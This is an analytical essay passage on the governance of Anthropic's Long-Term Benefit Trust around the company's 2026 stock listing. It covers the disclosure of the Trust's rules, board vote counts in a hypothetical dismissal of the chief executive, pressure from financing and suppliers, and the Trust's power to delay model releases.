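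In the report, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals. The first is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page explains as developing and deploying powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The others are to make safety a universal practice backed by law, to strengthen democracy and global stability, to expand prosperity, and to share AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic controls only part of whether the world meets these goals. If democracies grow stronger or weaker next year, nobody will know how much Anthropic contributed, and the company can reasonably deny having caused a decline.

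The report closes with a commentary from the Trust, which takes up at most two pages (17 and 18) after 12 pages of the company's assessment of itself. Even two pages a year could be valuable, because they give the trustees a regular occasion to address the public in their own name. Approval from the trustees would prove little, because the company publishes the report, but criticism would be much stronger evidence of their independence, particularly if it concerned a decision that had made Anthropic money.

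The examples in the foreword show why such decisions matter. Claude has helped teams respond to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and security specialists have used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These benefits involve little conflict between profit and the public interest, since Anthropic does well when people put Claude to good use. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University (not Jay Kreps, the former Trust director), told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

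The trustees are unusually well placed to report on that test. Each year they could list the major decisions on which Anthropic's leaders consulted them and identify any where the leaders rejected their advice, omitting details that would help a competitor or an attacker. Five years without a listed disagreement would also be informative, because journalists could then ask whether the leaders had been very responsible or the trustees very agreeable.

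### How the Trust's rules became public

For most of the Trust's history, outsiders could not read its rules. In September 2023, Anthropic described the Trust's purpose and general design but not the size of the majority that could override it. A month later, Morley and colleagues explained more of the trust agreement but also left out the important numbers.

AI Lab Watch complained that, as of May 2024, Anthropic had not said who was on the Trust or the board, or whether the trustees had elected the director they were due to choose in autumn 2023. Anthropic had been promoting the Trust as a check on its behaviour, but the public could not tell whether the trustees had used their main power.

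Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog, then obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the state of Delaware and shared them in an online folder. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the folder almost two years later, when he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for the documents. He noticed that the company had changed its stated purpose. In the 2021 certificate, Anthropic was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is probably no weaker, but the trustees are supposed to serve this purpose, and an outsider had to order state records to show how it had changed.

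| Date | What outsiders could read | Who made it available | What they still could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An announcement of the Trust | Anthropic | The certificate, the trust agreement and the voting agreement |
| October 2023 | A lawyers' summary of the design | Anthropic's outside counsel | The same three documents |
| 2024 | The certificates up to that year | Stein-Perlman, from state records | The trust agreement and the voting agreement |
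| October 2026 | An analysis of the certificate amended in September | loops | The same two agreements |
| 26 October 2026 | The S-1 and its exhibits, including the trust agreement | Anthropic | Apparently the voting agreement |

Published accounts of the Trust's powers still differed in October 2026. On 22 October, Bilanz called the Trust opaque and reported that it could block important decisions. Two weeks earlier, loops had found only a right to advance notice, which the Trust would have to use through its directors. Both may have been describing the same arrangement, since directors can vote a proposal down. But a trustee who can personally stop a sale has much more power than one who must first persuade four directors, and readers could not find out which description was right.

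Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. Rijo lists the trust agreement as exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as 99.2, so both are now public. The exhibits also include the investors' rights agreement, which loops had expected to contain special powers for the director elected by preferred stockholders. The US securities regulator uses the number 99 for additional documents a company chooses to file, so Anthropic may have published more than it had to.

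The voting agreement, which could limit the Trust's choice of directors, does not appear in Rijo's inventory. Private companies often end such agreements when they go public, and the exhibits include a stockholders' agreement that may have replaced it, so the omission is probably harmless. Anthropic could settle the question by saying whether the old agreement still binds the trustees.

According to KSL, the filing also provides for the board to divide into three groups of similar size once the founders' share has gone, with members serving three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission gets hold of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic declined to comment on the arrangements.

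The public waited 37 months to read the trust agreement, and for the last 23 of them the Trust had the right to elect most of the board. Investors then had a little over three weeks before trading began to study the agreement and a prospectus of more than 330 pages. Mowshowitz described filings of this kind as mostly repetitive boilerplate, with a few parts that matter a great deal. Anthropic created the Trust largely to protect people who don't buy its shares, but the agreement became public through a process designed to protect investors.

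### Was there a good reason for the secrecy?

The case for publishing the Trust's documents is that outsiders could not check Anthropic's description without them. Anthropic wanted people to trust it more because the Trust existed. How much more they should trust it depended on what the trustees could do against the company's wishes, and only insiders could read the documents that set out those powers. loops added that Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI models.

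In 2024 AI Lab Watch went further and treated the secrecy as evidence against the Trust. It argued that Anthropic could have disclosed a few percentages with almost no downside, so it had probably kept them private because they would look bad. That suspicion was sensible at the time but turned out to be too strong. When Stein-Perlman later read the thresholds in the certificate, he tentatively found them reasonable. This weakens the inference from secrecy to bad terms, but it makes the secrecy look even less useful to Anthropic, which had apparently let people suspect the worst about terms that one of its sharpest critics could accept.

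Anthropic does not seem to have given a detailed public reason for keeping the agreement private. One possible reason is that it considered the Trust an experiment, as it has called it, and may not have wanted to publish rules it expected to revise. But it could have published the agreement and then any amendments, as it must with its certificate of incorporation. Repeated changes might have looked bad, but they would also have shown outsiders what Anthropic was learning.

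The company may also have worried that hostile investors would use the agreement to plan an attack on the Trust. This is a better reason for secrecy, because someone who knows the exact threshold knows how many votes to collect. However, large existing investors presumably knew the terms or could have asked for them before investing, so secrecy would have hidden the terms more from the public than from the investors best able to use them.

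The third reason, commercial confidentiality, is a good one for some of Anthropic's contracts. Rijo reports that the company blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements before filing them, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. A competitor could use those numbers to negotiate with the same suppliers. But it is hard to see what it would gain from knowing how Anthropic's trustees choose their successors.

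AI Lab Watch suggested a compromise in which an auditor would read the agreement and publish an opinion of it. That would have been much better than nothing in 2024, but publishing the agreement itself would have been better still, because people disagree about what makes a good rule. An auditor who thinks trustees should be cautious might approve an override that a critic would find far too easy to use.

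### What outsiders still cannot see

A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post argued that most governance bodies work poorly and that outsiders should assume the same of a new one until they see strong evidence otherwise, even if such evidence is hard to provide. Another commenter replied that a body can fail because its rules are bad or because its members use good rules badly. Publishing the Trust's rules helps mainly with the first problem. Lawyers can now study how those rules would work in a dispute, but a contract won't show them whether the trustees ask hard questions.

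The stock listing will help a little with the second problem, because US companies with listed shares generally have to announce within four business days that a director has joined or left. That will make a long vacancy like the one Kreps left harder to overlook. But these rules apply to the company and its board. In October, loops noted that the Trust did not have to make public filings about itself. The public may therefore still depend on Anthropic to announce a trustee's departure, and has no right to learn what the trustees advised.

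Some of this privacy is useful. The trustees depend heavily on what executives tell them, and executives would tell them less if every conversation might become public. But the trustees could disclose some of their advice after a delay. The US Federal Reserve, which Bernanke used to lead, releases minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Its members can speak fairly freely, knowing that people will eventually judge what they said. The trustees could publish a summary of their main advice a year after giving it. That delay would protect most business plans, and the summary would still matter because the same people would be in office.

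Regularly explaining themselves would also prepare the trustees for a crisis. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the Trust an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". It published that announcement on its own website, as it did Shah's account of the Trust's role when it announced Narasimhan's appointment. Relying on Anthropic's website works well when everybody agrees, but it would work badly if the trustees removed a director for ignoring a safety warning and Anthropic's leaders took the director's side. Staff would probably hear the leaders' version at a company meeting or in an internal message before the trustees found a way to reach them.

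OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in November 2023, and most employees had little previous experience of them. Anthropic's trustees could avoid this by setting up a website they control and a direct way to write to all staff. They should also decide in advance how much evidence they would disclose if they removed a director. They might still lose the argument, but employees would hear their side before deciding whom to support.

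## What would happen if Anthropic's board tried to dismiss its chief executive

Anthropic's board has never tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, and there is no evidence that he has ever misled the board, so a comparison with OpenAI has to rest on a hypothetical case. Suppose Amodei tells the directors that a new model has passed its safety tests, and a week later they learn that the researchers had not finished testing it. The Trust directors decide that they can no longer rely on him. Anthropic's directors would then have much the same complaint about Amodei that OpenAI's directors had about Altman.

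### Counting the votes

This scenario assumes that every Trust director votes to dismiss Amodei and every other director who votes supports him. It also assumes that a simple majority is enough and that no private agreement requires more.

| | May 2024 | October 2026 | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Directors in office | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Trust directors | 1 | 3 | 4 |
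| Everyone votes | 1–3, he stays | 3–3, he stays | 4–3, he goes |
| Dario Amodei stays away | 1–2, he stays | 3–2, he goes | 4–2, he goes |
| Both Amodeis stay away | 1–1, he stays | 3–1, he goes | 4–1, he goes |

In November 2023, when Israel was telling investors that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic, the Trust had not yet elected anyone to the board. By May 2024 it had elected Kreps, who could have removed Amodei only with the help of Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Israel's promise was fairly likely to hold at the time, largely because the Trust had so little power, but it became less likely to hold with each seat the Trust filled.

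By October 2026 the result would have depended on Amodei's own vote. The board still had an empty seat on 27 October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. Under the rule that loops found, the chief executive cannot break a tie if he has a conflict of interest, as he plainly does when the board votes on his own job. But a tied vote would have left Amodei in place, so it matters more whether he could have cast his ordinary vote. Delaware law does not automatically stop a director with a conflict from voting, although the conflict makes the decision easier to challenge in court. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, would also have had a conflict.

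Dario Amodei might even have kept his job by attending the meeting and abstaining. Under Delaware's default rules, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, so if all six had attended, three votes to dismiss him would have been one short. A meeting also needs a majority of all the seats, including empty ones, which means four directors out of seven. The two Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have prevented a vote by staying away, unless Anthropic's bylaws allowed a smaller quorum.

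A full board removes most of these obstacles, because the four Trust directors could meet without the other three and outvote them if they came. But they would need all four of their votes. If one of them sided with Amodei while he stayed away, the board would split three to three and he would keep his job.

### The first days after a dismissal

Amodei would lose his job as chief executive but keep his seat on the board. Directors of a Delaware company generally cannot remove one another, and the founders now control his seat through their votes. He could therefore attend the next meeting, read the board's papers and argue for his return, whereas Altman lost both positions at OpenAI at once. Amodei's power to break ties, if it survived the listing, would pass to the new chief executive only if that person was also a director.

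Several groups could then respond lawfully, at very different speeds.

| Group | What it could do | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who opposed the dismissal | Call another vote | Hours or days |
| Trustees | Replace Trust directors, either to reverse the dismissal or to defend it | Days, if they have candidates ready |
| Founders | Block a merger, or overrule the Trust with the employees' help | At once for a merger, probably weeks for the Trust |
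| Employees | Vote on one of the Trust directors and on overruling the Trust | Probably weeks |
| Outside stockholders | Sell their shares or sue | At once to sell, months to get a judgment |

The quickest way to reverse the decision from outside the board would be through the trustees, who could replace the directors who had voted for it with people who would bring Amodei back. An angry investor would presumably first contact Shah, Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs, the four trustees in office when the company listed its shares. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could replace the directors.

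The trustees could also use their power to replace directors to defend the dismissal. Suppose one Trust director votes to remove Amodei and then gives way when the staff protest, as Sutskever did. On a full board, the directors other than Amodei would then be tied, so that change of mind alone would not restore him unless he could vote on his own return. The trustees would still want to replace that director before a second one gave way.

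However, the trustees fully control only three of the board's seven seats, one short of a majority. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for its fourth, "designated" seat, 凤凰网 reports. It can also refuse to approve the removal of the director in that seat unless the Trust has accused them of misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide by vote. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, KSL reported.

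This rule gives employees a reasonable say over one director in an ordinary year, but it could decide the outcome of an attempt to dismiss the chief executive. If the designated director changed their mind about the dismissal and the trustees tried to remove them, the committee could refer the removal to employees whose chief executive had just been dismissed. The trustees might avoid that vote by alleging misconduct, but a change of mind would hardly qualify.

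The founders could stop the board from rescuing the company by merging it with a competitor, an option OpenAI's directors briefly considered. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, they would probably struggle to do it in five days, because Delaware generally requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting. A written vote would be quicker, but only if Anthropic's rules allow one.

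The founders' opinion would probably matter more than their formal powers. If four of the seven thought Amodei should be dismissed, they would control the founders' share, and he would have no realistic way to overrule the board. If the other six all supported him, the directors would have to recruit someone to run a company whose best-known leaders wanted him back. A sensible board would try to find out what at least a few of the founders thought before voting, but asking them would risk the secrecy that OpenAI's directors believed they needed.

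Outside stockholders could do the least. If they sued, a judge would be unlikely to rule within days and would probably defer to directors who had investigated carefully. But Anthropic's share price would move publicly and immediately, and a steep fall could frighten directors who were otherwise sure of their decision. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023, though *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Microsoft's stock fell when news of the OpenAI dismissal broke.

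Staff could also threaten to resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's did. Employee votes give them a lawful alternative, but a threat to leave is faster and does not require winning a vote. The directors' best defence would be to explain the unfinished safety tests to the staff on the first day.

### Money and computing power

Time reported in 2024 that Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and was entitled to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment. Amodei told the magazine that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic were "just worlds apart" from that deal.

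He was right about ownership, because both companies have much smaller stakes. Anthropic also buys from more suppliers than OpenAI did. Zinner notes that five of the seven companies in the private share sale already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. If one of them stopped supplying it, Anthropic would suffer badly, because spare capacity on that scale is hard to find quickly, but it could probably keep running.

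Anthropic is also much better able to survive a few months of dispute with investors than OpenAI was in 2023. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which raised about $117 billion more after fees. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. At that rate, the combined cash would last about three and a half years, even if Anthropic earned nothing.

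The longer-term commitments are less reassuring. They total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, so Anthropic has to keep growing very fast to pay for them. Some of its financing also depends on that growth. According to Rijo, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner found that $10 billion of Google's financing remained available after Google bought shares at the listing. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs its chips.

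The largest such contract is with Broadcom, which agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Rijo reports that the rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Terms like these can influence a board even without a threat from a supplier, because Anthropic may lose access to money it was counting on if directors delay a model and sales fall below a target. Zinner rightly cautions that a supplier may hold such rights without having used them to pressure the company.

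Suppliers also have reasons not to punish Anthropic. A company that cut it off would lose one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had less to fear in 2023, because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had offered to hire the people who made it. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude, but neither is known to have the rights to continue Anthropic's research without it, so they are probably less able than Microsoft was to reverse a dismissal within days. However, their influence on how fast Anthropic's leaders think it must grow could last for decades.

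### The argument that staff and suppliers pull the company towards profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, expecting to profit more by running it irresponsibly. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, reasoning that one sale will not affect the outcome. Directors who want to remain in control therefore put profit first, so that a bidder has little to gain. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

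Anthropic has strong defences against this kind of drift. The founders can outvote a hostile bidder, and the law lets its directors turn down a high offer for the public's sake. The main concern in the chapter, however, is employees and suppliers who own shares. Workers on a fixed salary usually prefer caution, because they could lose their jobs if the company failed and would gain little if it did very well. Suppliers awaiting payment have a similar reason to want a stable customer. Both groups can become less cautious once they own shares.

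Suppose an early release has a 95% chance of raising Anthropic's share price by a fifth and a 5% chance of ruining the company. An engineer with no shares gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses a job if it fails. An engineer with $5 million of shares gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, an average gain of $700,000. This engineer has a strong financial reason to want the release and, unlike an ordinary stockholder, can stop working if the directors refuse. The chapter predicts that this combination will push Anthropic towards profit however well its rules protect the board from stockholders.

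Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, also doubts that creative structures can restrain the profit motive. He and Frazier discussed what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it is in "stark tension with profit". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the listing to test whether Anthropic's commitment will last.

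Daniel Colson gave Time an example of how the pressure might work. Anthropic believes it must train leading models to do good safety research, and those models are expensive. If the money ran out, the directors might have to choose between letting the company collapse and accepting a large technology company's terms. They could accept in good faith, because they thought the world needed Anthropic to survive. I think this is the hardest version of the argument to answer because it applies even to directors who care only about the mission.

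There are several good replies to this argument. Anthropic's cash makes Colson's choice unlikely for the next few years. Some of its suppliers also have more to lose than to gain from a gamble. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing but could end up with $42 billion of its debt. A lender gets no extra interest if a risky model succeeds, so by the chapter's own reasoning Broadcom should usually favour caution. Amazon and Google fit the argument better because their stakes are much larger.

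The engineer's calculation also counts only money. Someone who thought the 5% risk included many deaths would not accept it for $700,000, and Anthropic has probably attracted more people who think this way than most companies have. The staff rebellion at OpenAI is only moderate evidence that such people would put money first, since the staff also had other reasons to rebel.

*Amoral Drift* suggests two ways to reduce the pressure. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it had met safety goals and fewer if there had been accidents. Because a board that had already drifted might judge the results generously, an outside body like the Trust could judge them instead. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers might appear long after the company had handed over the shares.

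The other suggestion is to borrow from investors who care about the mission and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The company might not have to repay the loan if it met its social goals, or the loan might convert into shares if the company abandoned them, which would dilute the existing owners. The chapter's main objection was that private companies would find too few willing lenders. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic can sell securities to the public, though a company with so much cash has little need to borrow.

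Tallarita and the chapter are probably right about a direct confrontation over the company's future. If the founders, most of the staff and the largest suppliers all oppose the directors, no arrangement of share classes is likely to protect the directors for long. The argument is weaker for decisions that harm each of these groups only slightly.

### Delaying a model or replacing a director

The Trust can try to restrain Amodei without removing him. In the example, the Trust directors could vote for a three-month delay because the tests were unfinished, and the board could end the delay early if the tests went well. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so a delay that cost a tenth of one quarter's revenue would cost about $1.7 billion, or less than 1% of the combined cash figure. Few employees would resign over such a delay, and few founders would want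 a public fight to abolish the Trust.

Delaying a model might set back later products as well as reduce sales. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, so researchers might need the delayed model to develop the next one. He also concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Trust directors who wanted a year's pause would therefore be opposing the company's strategy as well as one launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The authority to pause for three months probably would, but the authority to pause for a year might not.

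The voting rules also help the chief executive more in a vote to delay a model's release than in a vote on his job, because he has no obvious conflict of interest over a release and so could vote. With six directors in office in October 2026, the three Trust directors could have dismissed Amodei by three votes to two if he did not vote, but a vote to delay a release would have failed in a three-to-three tie. It makes little sense for dismissal, the more drastic step, to be easier than a delay, and filling the fourth Trust seat would correct this.

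The directors would also need to hear about the release in time to vote on it, and Anthropic's prospectus does not clearly give them the final say. OpenAI's rules, as Stokel-Walker describes them, are clearer but favour management, because Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, though the safety committee can step in. Anthropic's Trust directors could settle the matter by passing a resolution that lists which releases need the board's approval. If all four Trust seats were filled, those directors could pass it on their own. They should do so before a particular model is ready, when nobody yet knows how much money the rule will cost.

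If Amodei released a model that the board had voted to hold back, he would be defying the people he legally answers to, and most of his staff would know it. He would be more likely to comply but argue for a shorter delay, or give the directors an optimistic summary of the tests. He would have less reason to take the board's smaller requests seriously if he knew that it could not survive firing him, so the Trust's lesser powers still depend somewhat on a credible threat of dismissal.

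The trustees could act even more quietly by declining to re-elect a Trust director who never questions management. They would not have to accuse anyone, and they could clearly instruct the successor from the start to ask for test results. They apparently need no one's permission to do this for three of the four seats. This is probably what the Trust does best, because it changes the board gradually and gives investors, founders and staff no single event to rally against. But it can't stop a release planned for next week, and the trustees can only use it well if they know how each director has behaved.

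The trustees may also have to act more slowly once the founders no longer share control over the board. Directors will then serve three-year terms, so the trustees might have to wait up to three years for a disappointing director's term to end. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate does not preserve the Trust's power to remove directors without cause, the trustees will lose much of their own control over the board at that point.
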